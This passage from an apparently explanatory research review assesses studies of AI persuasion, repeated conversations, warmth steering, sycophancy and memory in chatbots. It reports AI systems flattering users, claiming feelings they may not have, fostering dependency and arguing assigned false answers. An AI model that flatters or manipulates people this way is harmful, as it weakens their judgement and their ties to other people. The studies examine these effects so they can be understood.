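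A second study in the thesis found that people who remembered the conversation vividly tended to have changed their attitudes more. How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. People may retain the impression of having been convinced more than the reasons. The attitude change could also have caused the vivid memory, since people probably remember a conversation more vividly if it changed their mind.

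How much of the effect lasts may also depend on the topic, though the evidence is thin. The share that survived was somewhat lower for presidential candidates than for UK policies. US voters may have heard more contrary messages during the campaign, which can speed up the loss. But the margins of error overlap, and the two teams calculated persistence differently. The 36% and 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found for their two sets of issues are also too close to support any conclusion about topics.

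Finally, the result depends on who comes back. In the election study, assumptions about the missing 16% lowered the estimate from about a third to a quarter. In the ten-month follow-up, 31% were missing, but people who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage over humans remained under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. Similar return rates help keep the comparison fair, but people who answer a survey ten months later may pay more attention to arguments and remember them longer than the typical participant.

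### Why a small remainder does not imply small cumulative influence

The drop in an AI's effect from 12.9 points to 1.9 suggests that AI has little long-run influence on the opinions of a person who discusses a policy with it once and never returns to it. The same conclusion does not follow for regular users.

Suppose someone has the same kind of conversation about the same policy once a month, and we measure the total effect right after the tenth. If each conversation only restores the effect of the first, the total is 12.9 points. If each one adds its own full effect, the total is at least 30 points. The tenth contributes 12.9 points, and the nine earlier ones contribute at least 1.9 points each, because they are all less than ten months old and we assume their effects only shrink with time. The total could also be below 12.9 if the person has grown tired of the arguments. The follow-up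 doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, because nobody in it had ten conversations about one policy.

Some participants returned for further sessions, but the researchers were not trying to measure the effect of repetition. They mostly gave people a new issue each time and adjusted for the number of earlier conversations. They suggest future research on repeated conversations, which might sustain or compound the effects.

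The follow-ups also did not test whether a relationship with the persuader changes how easily a person is persuaded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This made the comparison between them fairer, but it also meant that nobody could knowingly build trust in a particular assistant over several sessions. The researchers note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. None of the follow-ups compared an AI that remembered earlier conversations with one that did not.

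A ten-month delay is also too long for studying people who use an AI every few days. For them, it matters more how much of an effect is left when they next open the app. Of the studies that measured attitudes several times, only the Waterloo thesis did so after as little as a week, when most of the changes were still there.

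## Experiments that repeat the persuasion attempt

To find out whether persuasive effects accumulate over repeated conversations, researchers have to bring the same people back. The few studies that have done so include one with four weekly debates, one with three weeks of recipe suggestions and one with two political dialogues two weeks apart. They give some hints about accumulation, but none shows whether a relationship with an AI makes people easier to persuade.

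### Four weekly conversations about one topic

Talk2AI, the dataset of 770 Italian adults mentioned earlier, dates from spring 2025. Each participant discussed a single topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with the same AI model in four weekly sessions of ten turns. The model, assigned at random, was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or one made by Mistral. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the resulting 3,080 conversations in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*.

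The AI in these sessions had no particular conclusion to argue for. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their view. According to *Talk2AI*, a hidden instruction then told the model to point out any fallacies in the participant's arguments, and later instructions told it to keep replies short and never let the participant change the subject. Cards on the screen encouraged participants to challenge the AI by asking for details, explaining why it was wrong or asking whether it was sure. People probably resisted more than they would at home, where they wouldn't see these suggestions.

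After each conversation, participants used sliders to answer four questions:

- How convinced were they of their initial arguments? (conviction)
- How much had the conversation changed their opinion on the topic? (reported opinion change)
- How much did it feel like talking with a human? (perceived humanness)
- If they had €100, how much would they keep rather than donate to an association working on the topic? (hypothetical donation)

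Participants' answers tended to stay where they started. People who were highly convinced after the first session rarely became much less so, and the median change in an answer from one week to the next was about 10 points out of 100. Carrillo and colleagues also divided the scale into five bands and found that people stayed in the same band more often than in a version of the data with the later answers shuffled, a pattern they call inertia.

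Inertia is weaker evidence against cumulative influence than it may seem. In the UK experiments described earlier, one conversation moved opinions by 9 to 13 points, so a typical weekly change of 10 points is compatible with effects of about that size. Someone whose conviction fell by 5 points a week, from 85 to 70, would stay in the same band throughout, because one of the five bands runs from 60 to 90. The first measurement also came after the first conversation, so the starting point already includes any effect of that conversation.

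The conviction question is also ambiguous. Participants wrote a new opening statement each session, so one who changed her mind in week two could truthfully report in week three that she was fully convinced of her "initial arguments", meaning the ones she had written that day. A study of accumulation would do better to ask participants every week how much they agree with the same statement, starting before the first conversation.

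Conviction stayed high, but reported opinion change varied more, with many answers between 60 and 90. In one example from the dataset paper, a participant gave 100 for conviction and 50 for opinion change after a conversation about climate change. These answers can be consistent because the opinion-change question doesn't specify a direction, and a conversation can strengthen a view or add detail to it. Carrillo and colleagues treat the opinion-change answer as a person's sense of having been influenced, which may not match any lasting change in belief.

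The donation question comes closest to measuring behaviour, but the money was imaginary. Health programmes can ask about real actions between sessions, although the answers are still self-reported. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, a study of people preparing to quit smoking or vaping, a virtual coach called Kai proposed a new activity in each of up to five sessions. At the next session, it asked how much effort the person had put into that activity.

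### Are only some people persuadable?

Participants in Talk2AI filled in a questionnaire about trust before every conversation, with statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs [large language models] more than other people." Trust was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change. Agreeable people, extraverted people and people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) also tended to report more change.

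These results are the basis for the paper's title, which says that language models can persuade only psychologically susceptible people. The data support a weaker claim, that some kinds of people report more change than others. To justify the word "only", Carrillo and colleagues would have to show that the AI had no effect on everyone else, which requires comparing them with similar people who had no conversations. The study had no such group.

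Their model also can't reliably separate persuadable people from unpersuadable ones. It explained 34% of the variation in reported opinion change, and its typical error was about 25 points on the 100-point scale. A separate analysis found large, stable differences between participants. Measured characteristics of the people and conversations explained 17% of the variation, and allowing each person their own usual level raised this to 55%. Some people may really be moved more every week, while others may just put sliders further to the right.

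The link with trust has a similar problem. Trust may make people accept more of what an AI tells them, but people who think highly of AI may also be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. People with higher trust also tended to rate the AI as more human. From the second week onwards, trust scores could also reflect earlier conversations. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measured trust but did not change it.

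Results from Jones and colleagues give a reason to doubt self-reports of persuasion. They measured whether people changed their answers to factual and reasoning questions, and the AI's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. Talk2AI found the opposite. Its different topics could explain this, but people who enjoy thinking may also notice, and report, that an argument made them think. Ratings also did not match behaviour in another result from the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who had seen an adviser give four wrong answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still accepted its next answer.

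### Recipes with a recommended drink

In the Dutch study *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) tested a more conventional kind of persuasion. They invited people to chat with a text-based virtual assistant on 15 weekdays. Each day the assistant asked what they felt like eating and suggested a recipe. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a drink from Belvoir, a little-known lemonade brand. The 242 people in the analysis therefore each had about 15 conversations, only three of which included a persuasion attempt.

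After each recommendation, participants rated on 7-point scales how much they trusted the assistant, how much they liked the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Purchase intention | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

Attitudes to the brand rose by 0.36 points between days 5 and 15 (d of about 0.3). The day-5 rating came after the first recommendation, so this rise is roughly what we would expect if the second and third recommendations each added to the effect of the first.

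However, everyone received the same three recommendations, so other explanations remain. Participants saw the brand's name in every questionnaire, and people often come to like familiar things. The recommendations also covered different drinks, including a ginger beer, and some may have sounded nicer than others. Participants also rated two drinks brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a partial check. If those ratings had risen as much as Belvoir's, the recommendations would probably not have been the cause. But Ischen and colleagues analysed only the ratings of Belvoir.

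The study was designed mainly to test whether trust comes before or after persuasion. On each of the three days, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, but a single survey cannot show which came first. Those people might rate everything generously, or a good drink tip might have raised their trust.

With three measurements, the researchers could compare each person with his or her own average, which removes stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings. Suppose Pieter, a participant, trusts the assistant more than usual on day 10. If trust leads to persuasion, he should like the brand more than usual on day 15. If persuasion leads to trust, an unusually good opinion of the brand on day 10 should predict unusually high trust on day 15. A cross-lagged model compares these two paths.

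Ischen and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in trust on day 10, relative to the person's own average, was associated with a rise of 0.34 standard deviations in brand attitude on day 15. Trust on day 5 did not detectably predict brand attitude on day 10, and trust never predicted later purchase intention.

The model included twelve such paths between trust, brand attitude and the number of conversations, and only this one was statistically significant. Running twelve tests does not easily explain a p-value of 0.002. But the model fit the data poorly on two common measures, and something else that changed over time could still have produced the pattern. For example, if Pieter had cooked several excellent dinners in the second week, he might have trusted the assistant more on day 10 and felt better about all its suggestions on day 15.

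Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion needs some interaction before it unfolds. But growing trust can hardly explain why attitudes to the brand improved, because average trust stayed almost the same. The cross-lagged result concerns people whose trust rose or fell relative to their own average, and these changes nearly cancelled out across the group. Salvi and colleagues thought that trust or scepticism might grow, but the averages show little sign of either, at least after the first measurement on day 5.

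The study also couldn't test whether more frequent contact matters. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of the daily conversations, and most completed nearly all of them. The number of conversations was not linked to trust, but it varied so little between participants that this is very weak evidence against an effect.

### Two political dialogues

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether arguing with an AI could make Americans less hostile to political opponents. In the first session, 527 people wrote about a political issue, most of them in a dialogue with GPT-5.1. Some defended their own view against the AI, and others had to argue against their own view. Two weeks later, 350 returned for the same exercise on a new issue.

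Before and after each session, participants rated people who shared their view on the issue and people who opposed it. Among those who defended their own view, the gap between the two ratings shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first session. This reduction had disappeared by the start of the second session, so carry-over, as the carry-over model defines it, was close to zero.

The ratings in the second session concerned opponents on the new issue, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't tell how long the change lasted for the original issue. A participant might still have felt warmer towards opponents of postal voting while feeling no warmer towards opponents on the Ukraine war. The first dialogue also didn't shift opinions on three issues it hadn't covered, so its effects seem to have been narrow from the start. Political intolerance, measured separately, likewise fell in the first session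 and returned to its starting level before the second.

By contrast, people who had argued against their own view showed no significant change in their general tendency to take other people's perspectives during either session, but their scores rose in the two weeks between. They may have kept thinking about the arguments they had produced themselves. The finding was exploratory, the comparison included only 10 people who had written essays without AI, and there was no significant change over the study as a whole. Still, some effects may take time to appear, which is a reason to measure people before each session as well as after it.

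### Why repetition does not isolate the relationship

In Talk2AI, convictions about social issues hardly seemed to move over four debates, while in the lemonade study, attitudes to a lemonade brand improved slightly over three recommendations. These results are compatible, because people usually have firmer views about climate change than about an unfamiliar drink, and the recipe assistant pushed in one direction while the AI models in Talk2AI did not. Neither study gives a trustworthy estimate of how much repetition adds to an AI's influence.

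*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on methods, helps show what is missing. It splits the effect of a decision tool on an experienced user into two parts:

effect on an experienced user = immediate effect + effect of earlier exposure

The immediate effect is the one the tool would have at that moment on someone using it for the first time. Earlier exposure can add to it or subtract from it, for example by changing how often people follow the tool's advice. (The paper calls this second part the habituation effect, even when it makes the tool more influential.)

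For the lemonade recommendation, the immediate effect on day 15 would be its effect on people who had never used the assistant. Ischen and colleagues included no newcomers on day 15, and Talk2AI included none in week four.

Adding newcomers would show the effect of earlier exposure, but not whether that effect came from trust in the assistant or from remembering the first two recommendations. Separating these explanations requires the four-group design described earlier. Trust is also a poor proxy for a relationship in these two studies, because many Talk2AI participants probably had that trust before the study began, and trust in the lemonade study was already fairly high at the first measurement.

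Jones and colleagues came closer to testing susceptibility because they randomly assigned the kind of history each person had with the AI. All the conversations took place in one sitting, but the AI could refer back to earlier ones. The AI was more persuasive after a record of accurate advice than after a record of wrong advice, but only when participants learned the correct answers.

History can therefore change how persuasive an AI is, even without anything like a bond. In one of the experiments, some participants had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line hint with its recommended answer. Among those who learned the correct answers, hints with a perfect record succeeded 25% of the time, while hints that had always been wrong succeeded 6% of the time. People had apparently learned whether the source was worth following. Changes in people's confidence suggested that a good record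 might help more in conversation than in hints, but the evidence was borderline.

The AI's behaviour can also change over repeated conversations. Jones and colleagues told their models to defend an assigned answer, but when that answer was false, the models gave in during 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. This increase may have happened because models follow instructions less well as the text they must track gets longer. An AI that gave in rarely persuaded anyone who had disagreed with it. GPT-5, used in the last experiment, never gave in, so the problem may be limited to some models. But if an AI's influence appears to fade over several weeks, researchers should check the transcripts before concluding that people have learned to resist it.

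## Trials that vary the AI's warmth, flattery or memory

Three newer trials randomly assigned each person to an AI that behaved in a particular way over repeated conversations. Talk2AI and the Dutch recipe study also brought people back several times, but neither varied how the AI treated them. In the first of the newer trials, the AI was warm or cold. In the second, it flattered people, stayed neutral or challenged them. In the third, it either started afresh each day or had some information about the person. Within each trial, the groups that used AI had the same schedule of conversations, so differences between them should reflect the AI's behaviour rather than the amount of contact.

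Trials of this kind are older than ChatGPT. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions, describes a month-long study in which Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard found that a computer agent's deliberate efforts to build a relationship could affect how much people liked it, trusted it and wanted to continue. The newer trials also mostly measure how people feel about the AI. Whether it changes what they believe or do about anything else is a separate question, so the exact wording of the survey questions matters.

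### Setting the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) signed up 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished. Each person talked to one of five versions of the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from the coldest, which was formal and distant, to the warmest, which joked, claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and acted as if it cared about the bond.

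The researchers could have created these versions with written instructions. They instead used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations. A language model converts the text it has read into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. During the trial, the model ran with:

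new activations = original activations + λv

Here λ is the dose, set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unaltered. In a separate study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, and the replies stayed almost equally coherent across doses.

A steering vector suits a month-long trial because users can't easily undo its effect. In one test, simulated users asked the AI to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. Models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The unaltered model shifted about as much as the instructed ones, so the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

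Changing the dose also changed how sycophantic the model was. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest dose to 89% at the warmest, so some of the effects below may come from flattery. The cold versions were also colder than most products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.27. Switching from an ordinary assistant to a warmer one would therefore probably change people less than the difference between the trial's warm and cold groups suggests.

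The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about their emotional and personal lives, and half to debate UK policies with an AI that argued in favour. Separately, they randomly gave half of the participants an AI with memory. GPT-4o summarised each of their conversations, including facts about the user, their feelings and the advice the AI had given. From the second day, the researchers added these summaries to the model's instructions and told it to use them. For everyone else, the AI started each conversation with no information about the last one.

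### Falling appeal and growing attachment

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging they had found the AI, from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones after the first conversation but only 4 points higher after the twentieth, a 62% smaller gap. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. People found the two kinds of AI about equally helpful.

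Kirk and colleagues also measured what they call separation distress by asking participants every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and the gap grew by roughly 0.9 points a week. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. So people came to enjoy the warm AI less and to miss it more. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, in which "liking" something and "wanting" it can diverge.

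The trial comes closest to showing accumulation in its separation distress ratings, which rose more in the warm group than in the cold group after random assignment. But distress rose with every version of the AI, mostly in the final week. In the first three weeks, participants who felt sad on Friday would talk to the AI again on Monday, whereas in the fourth week the conversations ended for good. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a real farewell more than a steadily deepening bond. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose the pay, although that would apply equally to the warm and cold groups.

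Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting of the AI had gone up or down over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which they call the dependency profile. There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI, compared with those who debated politics with a cold one.

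"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which is better understood as a possible early sign of dependency than as a count of people who had become dependent. A person fits the profile if their liking falls and their wanting rises, even if both barely change, and wanting rose for about two-thirds of all participants. The comparison also partly repeats the result about novelty. Warm versions started out more appealing and had further to fall, so more of their users would show declining liking even if their wanting was no different.

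Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that exaggerated emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, much as a nearly human robot can seem uncanny. A trial that compared only a very cold AI with a very warm one would have missed this peak and underestimated how attached people can become.

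Using a warm AI for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with worse emotional health than those who debated politics, but the difference was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations. Personal conversations can therefore be more appealing at first without being better for people.

### One conversation compared with a month

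Participants also answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AI assistants are actually conscious, have emotions or feel pain when someone insults them. Most did not believe this, but people who had spent a month with a warm version scored 4.9 points higher on these questions than people who had spent it with a cold one. They also rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. The influence on belief therefore extended beyond the AI that people had talked to. The warm versions claimed feelings and experiences of their own, so their users had spent four weeks hearing something like testimony that AI can have them.

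Unlike attachment, the belief that AI is conscious kept rising with the dose, in a roughly straight line. The warmest AI was less appealing than the moderately warm one but seems to have changed this belief at least as much, so an AI's influence may not depend on how much people like it.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool. Each person had one session with an AI and then no further contact until a survey about a month later. The trial randomly assigned people to the same arms as the first trial, so it gives its own estimates of the effects of warmth and emotional topics.

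| Difference on a 0–100 scale | One session, measured about a month later | Four weeks of sessions, measured at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in future AI companionship: warm minus cold | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
| Interest in future AI companionship: emotional minus political topics | 2.7 (not significant) | 7.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious: warm minus cold | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

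The two trials do not establish that these effects need repeated contact, although Kirk and colleagues say that repeated interactions are required before beliefs about one AI extend to AI systems in general. Each number in the table comes from a randomised comparison, but people were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them. The trials recruited separately, and people who agree to 20 conversations may be more interested in AI than people who agree to one.

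People in the month-long trial also answered straight after their latest conversation, while people in the other trial answered weeks after their only one, so a single conversation may have changed their beliefs about consciousness at first and the effect may have faded before they answered. As in Nadia's case, measuring accumulation would require randomly assigning some people to have their only session in the final week.

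At the end of the conversations in both the month-long and single-session trials, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and asked whether they wanted to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay. After the month, 44% chose to do it, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Participants in both trials chose soon after talking to the AI, so recency can't explain the gap, but differences in who signed up could. Some participants may also have said goodbye out of politeness, as many people do when they thank chatbots, and a month of conversations gives a polite person more reason to say something at the end.

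### Three weeks of flattery

The steering vector changed flattery along with warmth. A trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, separates the two better. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with GPT-4o over three weeks. Each of these groups used a different version, but all three versions had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version agreed with and supported the user's views. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models tend to flatter by default, a second step removed affirming phrases from its replies. The challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. The fourth group had no conversations and answered only the first and last surveys.

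The researchers chose topics on which the AI's agreement could do harm. Participants discussed plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

Every week, participants rated separately how inclined they were to ask the AI and to ask close friends and family for personal advice. They generally preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

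The shift appeared early and then stayed about the same for the rest of the three weeks. Repeated flattery apparently maintained the effect without adding to it. But the first weekly survey came after several conversations, so the effect could have built up over those and then levelled off. We can't tell how much of it the first conversation produced, because the survey at the start asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the chatbot the person had been using.

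The flat trend also gives only limited evidence against the path-dependence model. Participants had a fixed four conversations a week, so someone who came to prefer the AI could not talk to it more often during the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues tested free choice separately by having 500 people briefly try all three versions without labels. Of these, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, often because they felt it understood them best. People who choose their own AI may therefore end up with more flattery than they would get by chance.

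Participants who had talked to the sycophantic AI for three weeks were also less satisfied with their social interactions in real life. Their average rating was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (d = 0.20). The researchers had planned to examine this outcome but classed it as exploratory. They detected no difference in time spent with other people. This suggests that any change in behaviour would have come after the change in how people viewed their relationships.

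The trial did not detect that people in the sycophantic group felt less understood by other humans than those in the neutral group (d = −0.08), or that they had less intellectual humility, meaning willingness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). Nor did it detect that they rated themselves more favourably relative to the average person (d = 0.06) or felt more certain about their own perspective. Three weeks of agreement may still have made people more self-righteous, but by too little for this trial to detect.

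The word "effortful" in the paper's title comes from a different experiment. After a single conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26). Both reactions could make people ask others for advice less often, but the researchers measured them immediately and did not check whether participants later talked to others about the problem.

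Over the three weeks, people did feel increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. Kirk and colleagues found instead that perceived understanding fell over four weeks. Several explanations are possible, because half of their participants were debating policy and the study used a different model and a longer daily schedule. Repeated contact alone cannot explain both trends.

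Ibrahim and colleagues also estimated that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift in advice preference, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and positive mood for 34%. The shares total more than 100% because the feelings overlap. The researchers randomised flattery but not the feelings, so people who felt more understood may also have differed in other ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that the effects of sycophancy on their main outcomes depended on agreeableness, prior trust in AI advice or the strength of a person's social network. Such differences may still exist, because detecting them requires more data than detecting an average effect. But the trial gives no reason to think that only a vulnerable minority responds to flattery, in contrast to the claim, based on the Talk2AI results, that AI persuades only susceptible people.

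### Five days with and without memory

In *Tailored to you*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it matters if an AI knows things about the user. They analysed data from 992 people who had a 15- to 20-minute conversation about relationships on each of five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries, forgiveness or planning a difficult conversation.

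The control group's AI kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory group's AI received a growing summary of the earlier conversations. The survey group's AI had a profile from the first day, based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, values, recent life events, hobbies and goals. Participants rated both personalised versions clearly more personal than the control version.

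In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days went on. They rated their closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles, representing themselves and the AI, and the average rating rose by 0.15 points per session. Agreement with "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" rose by 0.08 points per session on a 7-point scale. Ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness also rose.

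(The paper gives the rise in closeness as a d of 0.19 per session, which looks as large as the effects of flattery. However, it divides by the typical variation within one person's answers, which is much smaller than the variation between people. With the more usual denominator, d would be roughly 0.07 per session.)

Akbulut and colleagues attribute these increases to repeated exposure. Their trial can't establish this, because the increases occurred in every group and random assignment only supports causal conclusions about differences between groups. Something else that everyone experienced could have caused them. People spent five days thinking about their relationships, which might have made them feel more open even if they had written in a diary instead of talking to an AI. They got used to the questionnaire. If everyone took the daily topics in the listed order, the topics also became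 more personal, going from what makes a healthy relationship on the first day to a time when someone had hurt them on the fourth.

An untreated group would help with questions that people can answer without having used the AI. For example, participants found it 0.74 points more acceptable by the end of the five days for people to share intimate information with AI. If people who took the same surveys without talking to the AI had changed just as much, the conversations could not have been the cause. An untreated group would not be enough for measuring the effect on closeness, because people can't say how close they feel to a chatbot they have never used. The researchers would need newcomers who had their first conversation on the fifth day, about the same topic.

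The same gap applies to Akbulut and colleagues' findings on human advisers. After the study, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. This fits the idea that AI displaces other people, but it is another before-and-after change. Only the survey profile's effect comes from a randomised comparison, and it was in the opposite direction. People whose AI had the profile ended up more comfortable consulting experts than the control group (d = 0.29).

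Memory itself mostly added nothing detectable. The memory group felt no closer to the AI than the control group did, did not grow closer faster, and did not report deeper conversations or more regret about what they had shared. There were a few exceptions in exploratory analyses, for which the researchers did not correct for the number of tests:

- An automated count of personal statements in the transcripts rose faster with memory, although participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate.
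- People in the memory group became less willing than the control group to agree that seeking advice or emotional care from chatbots is acceptable.
- In a final task, people in the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's sensible suggestions.

The trial had about 16 outcomes, so we should expect one or two such findings by chance. The findings also don't fit together well, because if memory drew people in, we wouldn't expect it to make them less accepting of advice from chatbots.

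The final task comes closest to testing susceptibility. Participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn money for each valid one. An assistant offered ten sensible suggestions and ten impossible ones, such as slicing bread. Everyone saw the same suggestions on the same new subject, so a difference between the groups would have to come from their earlier conversations. People who had used the AI with memory accepted, on average, about half a sensible suggestion more than the control group, but hardly any more impossible ones. If the result is real, memory made people more willing to use help without making them accept bad advice. This interpretation also depends on whether participants thought of the assistant as the AI they had been talking to all week.

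After the first session, the memory group was 0.34 points less willing than the control group to act on the AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That could explain a similar gap in the survey group, but the memory group's AI had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, its instructions already told it to personalise its replies, and this difference, rather than memory, may explain the gap. To isolate the effect of memory, a trial would need to give both groups' AIs the same instructions and vary only whether a summary is present.

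### Is memory too thin, or the time too short?

Kirk and colleagues also found little effect of memory, with about 1,000 people in each arm and four times as many sessions. Their AI with memory was no more likeable, engaging or helpful, and users' emotional and social health was no different. But people saw it as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3.0 points out of 100, compared with 14.5 points for warmth. They also rated AI assistants as seeming 4.5 points more conscious. Akbulut and colleagues did not ask these two questions, so the trials don't contradict each other.

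When Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, the average answer was 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without, so failure to notice the memory is not a good explanation for the result.

Five days may be too short for memory to matter, since even on the last day the AI has only four earlier conversations to draw on. But if that were the main reason, Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial should have found clearer effects. The two trials differ less in total contact than in length. Kirk and colleagues' 20 short conversations add up to two or three hours, and Akbulut and colleagues' five longer ones to about an hour and a half. Some people spend that long with a companion app in a day. Neither trial shows how an AI affects someone after talking with them throughout a job change or a divorce.

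The memory probably also contained little information. In both trials it consisted of summaries of conversations on topics the researchers had chosen, and half of the participants in the longer trial debated policy, where details about their lives were of little use. Akbulut and colleagues told their AI to draw subtly on what it knew and not to mention that it had a summary. This may make conversation more natural, but it gives people fewer moments when the AI visibly remembers something important, as a friend would. Akbulut and colleagues note that an AI with access to someone's emails, calendar or browsing history might have different effects.

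People can also feel that an AI knows them when it has no memory. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those who talked to a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those who talked to a cold version did. In the flattery trial, people felt increasingly understood by an AI that kept no memory of earlier sessions. If warmth and agreement already create this impression, memory has less to add. A fairer test of memory might give it to a cool, neutral AI and see whether people still become attached.

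The shorter trial could also have missed small effects, because Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect differences of d = 0.30 or more. Their estimate for closeness is compatible with memory adding up to about 0.09 points per session, more than half of the rise in the control group. An effect of that size could matter over a year if it continued. The longer trial is more informative about small effects because it had more people per arm, but it did not use the same measure of closeness.

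People may write less to an AI with memory as they keep using it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of an emotional-support agent with memory for 14 days. They used it about as often throughout, but their opening accounts of what had happened became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter by the end. Their ratings of its help rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They may have learned which details were useful, or relied on the agent to remember the rest. Counts of personal statements are therefore an uncertain measure of a relationship, since people who already feel known may explain less.

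The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives little reason to expect large effects from personalisation. It concludes that prompting and post-training (further training that shapes a model's behaviour) make AI more persuasive than personalisation does. But knowing a few facts about a stranger differs from remembering months of someone's worries, so this finding may not apply to long-term memory. Memory might also increase an AI's influence without making anyone feel closer to it, for example if the AI remembers which argument worked last time. The results on closeness and likeability can't rule this out.

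### What attachment says about influence

Some outcomes in these trials measure influence. The clearest is the belief that AI is conscious, because the trial randomised warmth and the belief concerns the world beyond the conversation. Preferring AI to friends as a source of advice and being interested in future companionship also count, although both reflect only what people said they would do. Willingness to act on advice is weaker evidence still, because Akbulut and colleagues did not check whether anyone had acted on the advice.

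Separation distress, closeness, goodbyes and feeling understood are measures of attachment. They matter for wellbeing and could lead people to use an AI more. But a person can miss an AI and still reject its arguments, just as people often ignore the political views of relatives they love.

A single-session experiment shows why researchers should test this link directly. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants read a recommendation by experts. An AI then argued against it, using the same counterarguments for everyone. Some versions of the AI were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

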